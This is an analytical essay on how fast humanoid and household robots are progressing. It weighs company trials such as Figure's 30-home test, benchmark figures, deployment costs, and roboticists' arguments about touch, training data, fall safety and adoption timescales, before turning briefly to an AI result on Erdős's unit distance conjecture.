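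Builders' private knowledge is most convincing when they report something unwelcome. In January 2026, Musk said the Cybercab and Optimus rollout would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*), and he has also listed the faults in Optimus's hands. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate in either case. Lowering expectations can be convenient, but these remarks agree with what other robot makers say about reliability, so his descriptions of current problems deserve more trust than his dates for solving them.

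Investment is not a better signal, even though investors can inspect a company's private results before paying. State of AI wrongly predicted that humanoid funding would trail off because investors would wait for evidence of customers who kept buying. Instead, the American company Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, about a third of the year's humanoid funding. The deal valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. State of AI concludes that investors were paying for the chance that humanoids would become a platform for many uses, and that in such a cycle money can arrive years before the evidence.

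A high valuation is compatible with serious doubt about whether a company's robots will work, and it doesn't show when investors expect them to. For example, if an investor thinks Figure has a 5% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, the company's expected value is $50 billion. A price of $39 billion then looks attractive, even though the investor thinks failure is 95% likely. State of AI now proposes to track what happens after the pilots end: whether customers renew their contracts, how many hours the robots work, how often people have to intervene, and what maintenance costs.

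## How well robots perform in trials and at work

Robot makers seldom publish how many hours their machines work or how often people have to step in. Rivière and Denain therefore used company demonstrations, research papers and interviews with roboticists to estimate what robots can do without human control. Their assessment for Epoch AI covers 14 tasks as of February 2026. For each task they judged whichever robot did it best, whether a humanoid, a fixed arm or a drone.

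### Epoch AI's five stages

The assessment puts each task at one of five stages:

1. Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in the lab: robots have shown most of the necessary abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled surroundings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or under restricted conditions.
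5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Success above 99%, possibly 99.9% |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | Over 95% success for an hour, about four times slower than a worker |
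| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success with t-shirts and shorts, 75% with harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | Robots have done parts of the job, but none has done all of it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots have grilled meat and made an omelette, but no general robot has made pasta or a salad |
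| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot holds planks in position while a person drives the screws |

Robots are much better at getting around than at handling things. All three navigation tasks in the assessment had reached pilot or production deployment, but only one of the other eleven tasks, warehouse picking, had done so. None of the six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory stages.

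The success rate for warehouse picking comes from interviews with roboticists, not from a published test. A robot that handles 1,000 items in a shift would fail ten times at a 99% success rate and once at 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that handles goods as different as books and bags of sweets, works in an area closed to people and alerts a worker to the rare item it cannot manage. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload heavy boxes faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first. Warehouses can make these arrangements because the work hardly changes from day to day.

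Cleaning a whole kitchen ranks lower than some of the tasks it involves. Rivière and Denain consider dishwashing and wiping each close to the third stage, but nobody has shown one robot cleaning a whole kitchen after a meal. Figure's humanoid has loaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started the wash, although it handled only larger items and no cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robot has wiped surfaces and cleaned a greasy pan.

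Most robots took three to ten times as long as a person. That is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people would mind if a robot took half an hour to fold their laundry while they were out.

### New places and new objects

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to repeat a success in a new place or with new objects. They advise readers not to assume transfer unless someone has explicitly shown it, which companies rarely do. For example, Physical Intelligence filmed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with a key. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those particular locks.

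Household robots need to transfer their skills to new settings more than factory robots do, because engineers can keep a factory the same, while people at home buy new pans, change the duvet and move the furniture. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this kind of transfer the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. The model it describes is one of the few for which there is evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence trained it on data from about 104 homes, and it tidied unfamiliar homes almost as well as a comparison model that had been trained in them.

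### Success on video

A company video can prove that a robot has done something at least once. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids reset a bedroom in under two minutes. They hang up clothes, take out the rubbish and make the bed together, each working out what the other is doing from its movements alone. The coordination is impressive, but a single successful take does not show how many attempts failed. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Figure trained this generation of control models on data from the places where they would work, so the video is no evidence that the pair could tidy a bedroom anywhere else.

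Other videos are even weaker evidence because companies often cut their footage or speed it up as much as tenfold. The Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black writes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (2026) that in staged clips of humanoids dancing or doing backflips, there is usually a person with a remote control out of sight. Figure's package-sorting demonstration was better evidence because it ran for an hour without cuts, so viewers could count the mistakes.

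Companies can quickly get a robot to complete a task for the first time. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for household robots, ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, he says that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within three months, including spreading peanut butter and washing a window.

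Physical Intelligence's robots were unreliable at these tasks, with an average success rate of about 52%, Rivière and Denain report. Most of the tasks had less than nine hours of task-specific training data. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He has nevertheless shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. The change is reasonable because he had thought even a demonstration was a long way off, but he still expects years of work between a laboratory video and a product.

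Physical Intelligence has since turned to kitchen appliances. As of February, few robots had operated any besides dishwashers. The company trained its newer model, π0.7, with task descriptions, detailed instructions for doing each task, computer-generated pictures of intermediate goals, and notes about each recording. It reports that π0.7 can follow instructions in unfamiliar places and carry out multi-stage tasks with various appliances. This would fill a gap in the February assessment, but the company chose and ran the tests itself.

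### Figure's trial in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure tested transfer on a larger scale. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its Figure 03 humanoid did three chores. Figure had trained the robot's model, Helix 2.5, first on Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, and then on examples of the three chores recorded in other places.

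The rules and results below come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of Figure's announcement.

| Chore | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | Fold all four and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy a living room | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
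| Make a bed | Place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, and spread the duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's own text gives the lower overall rate as 9%, but the counts in its chart work out to 8.3%.

The grading was strict. A trial counted as a failure if the robot left one toy on the floor or folded a towel but did not put it in the basket. It also ended in failure if a person had to intervene for safety. The robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. Figure kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of its training data for the chores, and used an AI model and then human reviewers to check for overlap. The robot worked with each home's own sofas and beds.

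The comparison is good evidence that the human videos helped. Both versions had the same design, training examples of the chores and test conditions, but only one had been through Index. If the 420 trials were independent, chance would typically move the 56% by no more than about five points either way. Trials in the same home share a bed and floor, so the real margin is somewhat wider, but not nearly wide enough to explain the gap.

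The gap does not measure how much home robots improved in 2026, because the weaker version started from scratch, while every leading company working on the hardest tasks already used broad pretraining in February. Comparing Helix 2.5 with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, is a better guide to progress. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that in homes it had never seen, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Helix 02 achieved in a single place where Figure had collected training data, and that it needed only half as much data about the chores.

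Although the homes and objects were new to the robot, Figure had trained it on all three chores. The company also prepared a separate version of the same base model for each chore. A robot could presumably switch between versions by itself, perhaps without the owner noticing. But a fourth chore would need its own training data, so a robot running Helix 2.5 is still far from general-purpose.

Figure also chose the chores, ran the trials and graded them. It published about four hours of video, which lets outsiders check some of the results. In one demonstration, the robot spent more than five minutes on four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials would last over seven hours, so four hours of footage at normal speed cannot include every trial. Rented homes may also be tidier than occupied ones. The trials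 may have missed everyday hazards that 爱范儿 mentions, such as LEGO bricks on the carpet and charging cables between sofa cushions.

Figure itself cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

### How small errors add up

A robot that is fairly good at every step of a chore can still often fail to finish it. Suppose emptying a dishwasher takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the robot's chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

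This calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that can try again. In a demonstration described by 智东西, Figure's robot missed its grip on the last toy, changed its angle and picked it up. If the dishwasher robot notices every failed step and gets one more attempt at it, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing rises to 98%.

| Success at each step | Ten steps without retries | Ten steps with one retry of each failed step |
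|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

Retries help only if the robot notices the failure and can still correct it. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but it can't undo a broken glass or overcooked pasta. If only half of the dishwasher robot's failures allow a second attempt, its chance of finishing falls from 98% to 77%.

Noticing failures is difficult too. Anthropic tested whether general AI models could supervise a robot's control model, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Newer AI models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. The combination still performed somewhat worse than the control model alone, except on tasks that the control model could not do by itself, where the strongest supervisors improved the results.

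Failures are not always independent. A robot that works perfectly in 19 homes and fails at every step in the twentieth also has a 95% success rate per step, but it finishes 95% of its jobs because all the failures fall in one home. Retries would not help there, and its makers would need to make the robot handle whatever is unusual about that home.

The same arithmetic in reverse gives a rough success rate per toy for Figure's robot. To put about 14 toys away 40% of the time, a robot must succeed with each toy about 94% of the time, including any retries. The version without Index completed the whole chore 5% of the time, which implies about 81% per toy. Training on the human videos therefore cut the failures per toy by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%, which made success at the whole chore eight times as common.

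Such figures could mislead forecasters in both directions. While a robot fails often, steady improvement at each step may barely raise the number of chores it finishes, but later that number can rise quickly. Halving the failure rate per toy once more would raise the robot's success at tidying from 40% to about 64%, a second halving would raise it to 80%, and a third to 89%. The important unknown is how long each halving takes, which a single trial cannot measure.

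### What the 88% failure figure measures

Outside tests avoid the problem of companies grading their own robots. The best-known result comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The report states that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated object-handling tasks. In *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, on the news site eWeek, Ticong (2026) applies the first figure to humanoids, writing that they still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, although the Stanford figure is for robots in general.

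The 12% almost certainly comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, the only other robotics benchmark listed in the same chapter. It consists of 1,000 everyday activities that a robot attempts in a simulated house. The tasks are "real" in the sense that people do them at home, but the figure does not come from physical robots. If this is right, both percentages come from software, so they do not show how much harder homes are than laboratories, although Stanford HAI suggests they do.

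Much of the gap may be due to the length of the tasks. If a household activity consisted of 19 steps, each as hard as a typical RLBench task, a robot with an 89.4% success rate per step would finish the activity about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, since activities vary in length and steps may be harder in one benchmark than in the other. Still, a robot could get both scores without being any worse at individual movements in a house.

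Figure's 56% and the Stanford report's result come from different tests, so they don't show that robots became almost five times better between the report and September. Figure's robot did three chores and was trained specifically for each, whereas BEHAVIOR-1K covers a far wider range of activities. Simulation also has its own difficulties, such as cloth and liquids that don't behave quite like real ones.

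Testing physical robots independently takes a lot of labor because somebody has to put every object back after each attempt. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments, which need fewer trials. In one such tournament, RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot control models, and each model receives a rating like a chess player's. A high rating shows that a model does better than the others, but all of them might still fail most of the time. The volunteers can also distort the rankings. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams signed up to judge the models but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

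### Robots that customers pay for

A customer who keeps paying for a robot is evidence that it is worth its cost on ordinary days, which a demonstration cannot show. The strongest cases involve narrow tasks. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics, whose napkin-folding robot ran for a day without help, also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. About 99% passed the quality check, so roughly 2,000 did not. A laundry can refold those by hand, but a care home could not accept that error rate from a robot that lifts patients.

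The carmaker BMW used Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, for ten months in 2025 at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Salvador reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 parts an hour. This long trial of one repeated job is good evidence that a humanoid can keep working in a factory, but BMW had to adapt the plant for it by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the mobile network. It is also unclear from the totals how often workers had to help.

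Newer models are entering warehouses on a small scale. HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026 that Amazon was running its own large robot model on 500 machines. That is about one in every 2,000 of Amazon's more than a million robots, most of which have little autonomy.

Signed contracts are weaker evidence than completed work. Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a two-legged robot called Digit, listed its shares in November 2026. Its filings list contracts worth $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, or $100,000 a year for each robot by Black's calculation. The latest version runs for 90 minutes and then charges for nine, so it could in principle work almost 22 hours a day. On that schedule all year, it would cost about $12.50 an hour, compared with $50 an hour if it worked only one eight-hour shift on 250 days. At the higher hourly cost, the customer would have much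 less reason to renew. The rollout of these robots begins in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet know how many productive hours customers will get.

A robot sold for home use may still need a human operator. The robotics company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. In October 2026 the company was still taking pre-orders, with the first American deliveries due by the end of the year. Salvador reports that NEO will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy, and that owners can book a remote expert for harder tasks. According to 爱范儿, however, remote operators with virtual-reality headsets take over for almost anything slightly complicated, such as fetching water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher or folding a sweater.

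Even a business customer may be paying for some human labour as well as the robot. Loki Robotics has run its one-armed cleaning robot in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but the company acknowledges that many unusual situations required a person to control the robot remotely.

The amount of operator help a robot needs determines what these services cost and how a forecaster should count them. If a robot needs an operator for 10% of its working time, one operator can look after ten robots at most, and fewer in practice because requests will overlap. At 1%, the limit is 100. Both services would look the same in sales figures, and both might satisfy a forecast that "robots will do housework by 2027", but only the 1% service comes close to removing the human labour. Companies rarely publish this percentage.

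The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that humanoid robots may go into homes first. Robots are much more reliable in warehouses, but homes may be less demanding in some respects, because a household robot does not need to match a worker's speed and its mistakes do not stop a production line. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot costing around $20,000 would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean by itself with more than 90% reliability. NEO already sells at that price but still depends on remote operators. Figure's robot worked without them in unfamiliar homes and finished a set of four towels 62% of the time.

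## Engineering arguments about touch, training data and safety

Several roboticists expect slow progress on humanlike robots. They argue that robots lack a usable sense of touch, that nobody has enough data to train them, that large walking machines are dangerous, and that new technology takes decades to spread.

### What a video of a hand leaves out

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued against Figure and Tesla's announced plan to teach robots manual skills mainly from video of people. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding t-shirts and picking things up. Figure argued that a humanoid sees and moves enough like a person for the skills to carry over.

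Both companies were relying on end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to get from input to output without engineers programming the steps between. It had already transformed three fields. Brooks argues that in each of them engineers had prepared the input with great care:

- For speech, programs cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. The methods come from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs.
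- For images, software arranges the camera's stream of numbers in a grid that keeps neighbouring points together. The network looks for the same patterns all over the grid, a design that goes back to research on the brains of cats and monkeys.
- For text, writing had already turned speech into strings of symbols. Engineers split these into about 50,000 standard pieces, called tokens, and GPT-3 represents each one by 12,288 numbers that capture its similarity to the others.

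People developed telephones, cameras and writing to share sounds, images and words with others elsewhere, but they have no similar tradition for touch. Nobody can record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else. Brooks therefore thinks it is probably "dumb" to expect a machine to learn dexterity from video.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. They come in four kinds, which differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some nerve endings in the fingers detect the tiny vibrations that occur when an object starts to slip. Muscles and tendons separately sense stretch and force.

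Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles several matches and takes four times as long, although she can still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand.

A robotics researcher who commented on the essay was struck that the woman in the videos, who had relied on touch all her life, needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. He was sure that with practice she would do as well as she had with touch. He added that his own group's robot hands can manipulate objects without any sensing, because their flexible material adapts to what they hold. He agreed with Brooks about humanoids, but he made a good objection to the videos, which show that people use touch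 but not that machines must.

Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires, and that no one without touch could pull the right object from a bag's inner pocket without looking.

When a third reader proposed infrared, ultrasound and other sensors as substitutes, Brooks said he did not disagree, because he was arguing only that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough. His claim is therefore narrower than his title, and a company could avoid his objection by adding sensors.

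Adding touch sensors to robots is difficult. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, reports that some companies have packed thousands of them into a robot fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use. Laboratories have begun to record touch. One MIT group attaches a robot hand fitted with touch sensors about ten centimetres from a person's hand, so that the two move together. Another MIT group records fingertip pressure while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

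A more general reply to Brooks is based on the success of language models. Many researchers once believed that a machine could not master language without some experience of the things that words refer to. Brooks acknowledges that language models managed without it, to his own surprise. Vision may likewise be enough for robots to learn to use their hands. But a language model both reads and produces text, whereas a robot that learns from video has to produce forces, which video does not record.

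Figure's trial in 30 homes is the closest thing to a test of Brooks's argument. Human video raised the robot's success rate from 8% to 56%, but the robot was handling towels, toys and bedding. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust AI, had already explained that folding is a poor test of touch because a robot can do it by pinching and releasing, with little force at the wrist and a precision of one to three centimetres. The robot can also see whether its grip is good. Figure showed that video helps with chores that need little touch. A better test would be to train two versions of the same robot, one with touch sensors and one without, to light matches or fasten buttons.

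### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculates how much practice robots are missing. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in Science Robotics, reasons as follows:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that companies use to train a large AI model.
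2. A robot needs video paired with a record of its own movements. The largest such collection he knew of held about one year of data.
3. Teams of people and robots had taken just under a year to gather it. At that rate, collecting as much as the AI models had would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg does not print the arithmetic behind the first step, but Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses convenient assumptions for reconstructing it: 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 100,000 years of reading day and night comes to

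100,000 × 8,760 × 60 × 300 × 1.3 ≈ 20 trillion tokens.

That is a plausible size for a training collection. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives "many trillions". Sawtell-Rickson's own estimate is only 20,000 years, while someone who read for eight hours a day would need 300,000 years. All these figures far exceed the amount of robot data. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model, equivalent to 14 months of continuous recording.

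The calculation assumes that an hour of robot practice is worth about as much as an hour of reading. Goldberg suspects that robots need more practice than that. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that language is a single sequence of words drawn from a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000, while a hand can move in about 20 independent ways, each of which multiplies the number of possible positions.

How much data robots need, however, depends on how regular useful hand movements are, which nobody has measured, so it cannot be estimated just by counting combinations. If each of the 20 movements had ten settings, a hand could take 10²⁰ positions, but there are more than 10²¹ possible strings of just five words. Language models can still learn language because most of those strings are nonsense and the rest follow patterns.

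The assumption of a constant collection rate has already failed. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robot data in less than a year, ten times as much as Physical Intelligence had. If collection starts at 10,000 hours in the first year, the time needed to reach the target of 100,000 years (876 million hours) depends almost entirely on how fast the collection rate grows.

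| Growth in yearly collection | Time to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|
| None | 87,600 years |
| Doubles every year | 17 years |
| Triples every year | 11 years |
| Grows tenfold every year | 6 years |

The cost of collecting 876 million hours of training data by teleoperation is less of an obstacle than the number of hours suggests. Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. At $20 an hour, the operators' wages would total $17.5 billion, about six times what investors put into humanoids in 2025.

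Variety in robot training data would be harder to buy than quantity. The internet is varied because huge numbers of people wrote about whatever interested them, but a million hours of towel-folding demonstrations would teach a robot little about dishwashers. According to Understanding AI, the largest openly available collection of robot demonstrations holds only 3,500 hours.

### Simulation, video and working robots

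Robots may not need to gather all this experience by teleoperation. Simulation already produces plenty of useful practice for walking, flying and backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, because grip depends on friction and slight changes of shape, which are very hard to measure. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run simulations, is more hopeful. Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab* describes the company's approach, which is to narrow the gap between simulation and reality with better graphics technology and to have language models write the goals that simulated robots practise.

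YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of Goldberg's target. He objects that software cannot recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional video, and he expects no solution in the foreseeable future. Figure's results are evidence against this, since human video improved its robot's success almost sevenfold, but they do not show that video can teach movements that need millimetre precision.

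Goldberg favours collecting data from robots already in commercial use. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels, and he recommends building such robots by combining machine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning explicit models of geometry and physics. Ambi's robots collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, and the company used that data to help the robots learn stacking, a quite different skill. They still drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help.

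Physical Intelligence's researchers say in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that they also want to put robots to work, partly to collect data on robot actions that the internet doesn't provide for free. Getting started is difficult because robots that can do only narrow jobs collect narrow data, and nobody will use a general-purpose robot until it works.

Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disputes the date. In the UC Berkeley News interview that The Robot Report carried, he said that humanoid surgeons and butlers will not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years". By the table above, that forecast is consistent with data collection tripling every year or growing more slowly. If collection grows tenfold every year, his own method gives an earlier date than his forecast allows.

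### LeCun's and Hurst's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics doubt that more of the current kind of data will be enough. MIT Technology Review reported their views in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Hurst called the premise "fundamentally flawed", and LeCun argued that the methods that worked for language do not work for robotics. LeCun had said at Davos in January that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful.

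If they are right, nobody can calculate a date from the growth of data, because progress depends on something that hasn't been invented yet. LeCun has a stake in the answer, because he left Meta to start a company based on a different approach (Stellar Moments, *Yann LeCun*, 2026). Hurst has less reason to understate the prospects of humanoids, because his company makes them, but he still expects robots that do useful work in homes to take ten years.

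Physical Intelligence's π0.7 shows how hard this objection is to test. The model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently without any training on that task. It seemed to be combining old skills to do something new, which LeCun and Hurst would not expect. The company then found a small amount of relevant material in its training data, which may explain the result.

Roboticists debated the same question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Russ Tedrake of MIT described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began recovering from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. This is the best kind of evidence for relying on data, because the robot improved at things no one had specifically taught it. Aude Billard of the Swiss institute EPFL warned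 that systems trained this way would be brittle, because robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Tedrake thought that robots would probably need both data and models, and that the work might take decades.

Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, compares today's learning methods to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for almost two hundred years but was no use for aeroplanes. He does not claim to know when neural networks will reach a similar limit. The comparison is a reason to doubt any forecast that simply extends a trend, but steam's long run suggests that the limit could be far off.

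### How hard a large robot falls

Walking humanoids can hurt people even if their hands and software work perfectly. Brooks explains that people walk with springy tendons that store energy from one step to the next, while most humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by driving powerful motors hard. If the robot falls anyway, its legs still carry the energy from the motors and can swing out and strike anyone nearby.

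The danger a humanoid robot poses grows much faster than its height, even if small ones seem harmless. Multiplying every length of a robot by *s* multiplies its volume, and so its mass, by *s*³. Brooks therefore calculates that a robot 50% larger has 3.375 (1.5³) times as much energy, and one twice the size has eight (2³) times as much.

These figures include only the effect of the extra mass, so they are right for a limb that swings at the same speed. When a larger robot topples over, its centre of mass also drops further, so the energy of the fall (mass times gravity times height) grows with *s*⁴.

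| Size | Mass, and energy at equal speed | Energy of a fall from standing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| 50% larger | 3.375 | 5.1 |
| Twice as large | 8 | 16 |

A robot 85 centimetres tall that weighs 9 kg, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 37 joules when it topples over. The same design at 1.7 metres weighs 72 kg and releases about 600 joules, roughly as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from three metres. Engineers could use lighter materials, but Brooks points out that a limb's strength grows only with the square of its size, so a larger robot may need proportionally thicker legs.

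Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A reader suggested cutting the power as soon as the robot detects a fall. Brooks answered that this does not remove the energy already in the moving limbs, and that the heavy machine would still fall on anyone in its way.

A reply on Brooks's site, evidently from someone at Agility, accepts the safety problem but disputes how much it will delay humanoids. Factories already keep many robots in separate work areas, so a humanoid can work in one under existing rules. Industrial safety standards need to expand to cover humanoids, and that work is under way. The writer called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its work area and join people on a factory floor. Two years from the essay's publication would be September 2027. Brooks was unimpressed, and said that approval is hard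 to get even for wheeled robots, which are inherently safer.

Robots can be kept apart from people in factories, but a home robot that helps someone out of bed has to be within arm's reach. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, said in an article excerpted by Longreads (2025) that he was not sure his company believed in home humanoids in the foreseeable future. A wheeled robot avoids most of the danger of falling, but Newman notes that stairs and cluttered floors are a problem for it. These safety concerns therefore suggest a longer delay for full-size walking humanoids in homes than for general-purpose robots.

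### Can AI shorten the decades?

Even a safe and dexterous robot would take time to spread. Brooks allows ten to twenty years for research and twenty or more for mass adoption. He says that waves of hype come and go much faster than either, and that reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of use at scale, as it did with domestic electricity and container shipping.

Newman describes a very different expectation, widespread among AI developers in San Francisco, that robots will soon do all physical labour. On this view, AI could shorten every stage. It could speed up research by writing control software and running simulated experiments, and robots could then staff the factories that make more robots.

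Brooks's own account of humanoids gives another reason to expect faster adoption. He says that software spreads slowly partly because businesses dislike changing how they work, but humanoids are meant to take over jobs without requiring such changes. If a robot could ever do that, one of the causes of delay he cites would largely disappear.

However, AI cannot speed up everything, because durability tests, safety approvals and factory construction all take time. If researchers produced a solid demonstration of general housework in 2030 and a finished product followed at once, Brooks's minimum periods would put mass adoption in 2050 and a reshaped economy in 2100. If AI halved both periods, the dates would be 2040 and 2065. Musk's forecast of well over a billion humanoids by 2036 is too early even for the faster schedule, while Bank of America's three billion by 2060 could fit either.

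The result also depends on the starting date chosen. Brooks counts sixty years of research behind modern neural networks, but only about ten from the image-labelling breakthrough of 2012 to today's language models. A computer-controlled hand was stacking blocks at MIT in 1961, so an optimist could argue that dexterity research has also gone on for decades and is due for a similar breakthrough. Brooks's time scales do not rule that out.

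### What would prove the arguments wrong

Some of these delays overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. If robots need touch, ordinary video is much less useful for training and the data gap widens, but both problems shrink if video is enough. Each argument could still be wrong even if the others are right.

| Argument | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Cameras alone cannot teach dexterity | A robot without touch sensors learns from video to button shirts and light matches reliably, using items it has never handled |
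| The data gap rules out general-purpose robots for at least ten years | One works in ordinary homes before September 2035 |
| More data of the present kind will not be enough | A model of today's type repeatedly succeeds at new tasks, after outsiders have searched its training data for anything similar |
| Full-size walking robots are unsafe near people | Regulators approve one for work without barriers, and injuries remain rare over several years |
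| Mass adoption of new hardware takes more than twenty years | Household robots reach a large share of homes within ten years of the first well-engineered product |

Evidence about safety may come first, because Agility's suggested date for a robot that can leave its work area is less than a year away. Black points out that the company listed its shares in November 2026, so investors will get quarterly updates that cover any safety or mechanical problems.

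## How machine-made creative work compares with the best human work

Creative work doesn't require robot hands or safety approval. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. There is less evidence from science. In literature and music, the evidence comes mostly from tests of whether a machine can pass for a person or imitate one.

### The unit distance conjecture

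In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours one unit away, and counting four for every point counts each pair twice.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a large grid of whole-number points, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the whole grid fivefold turns those distances into 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow better choices than 5. With the best choice, the number of pairs grows like *n* raised to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1.

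In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* pairs, where *δ* is a positive number that stays fixed as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

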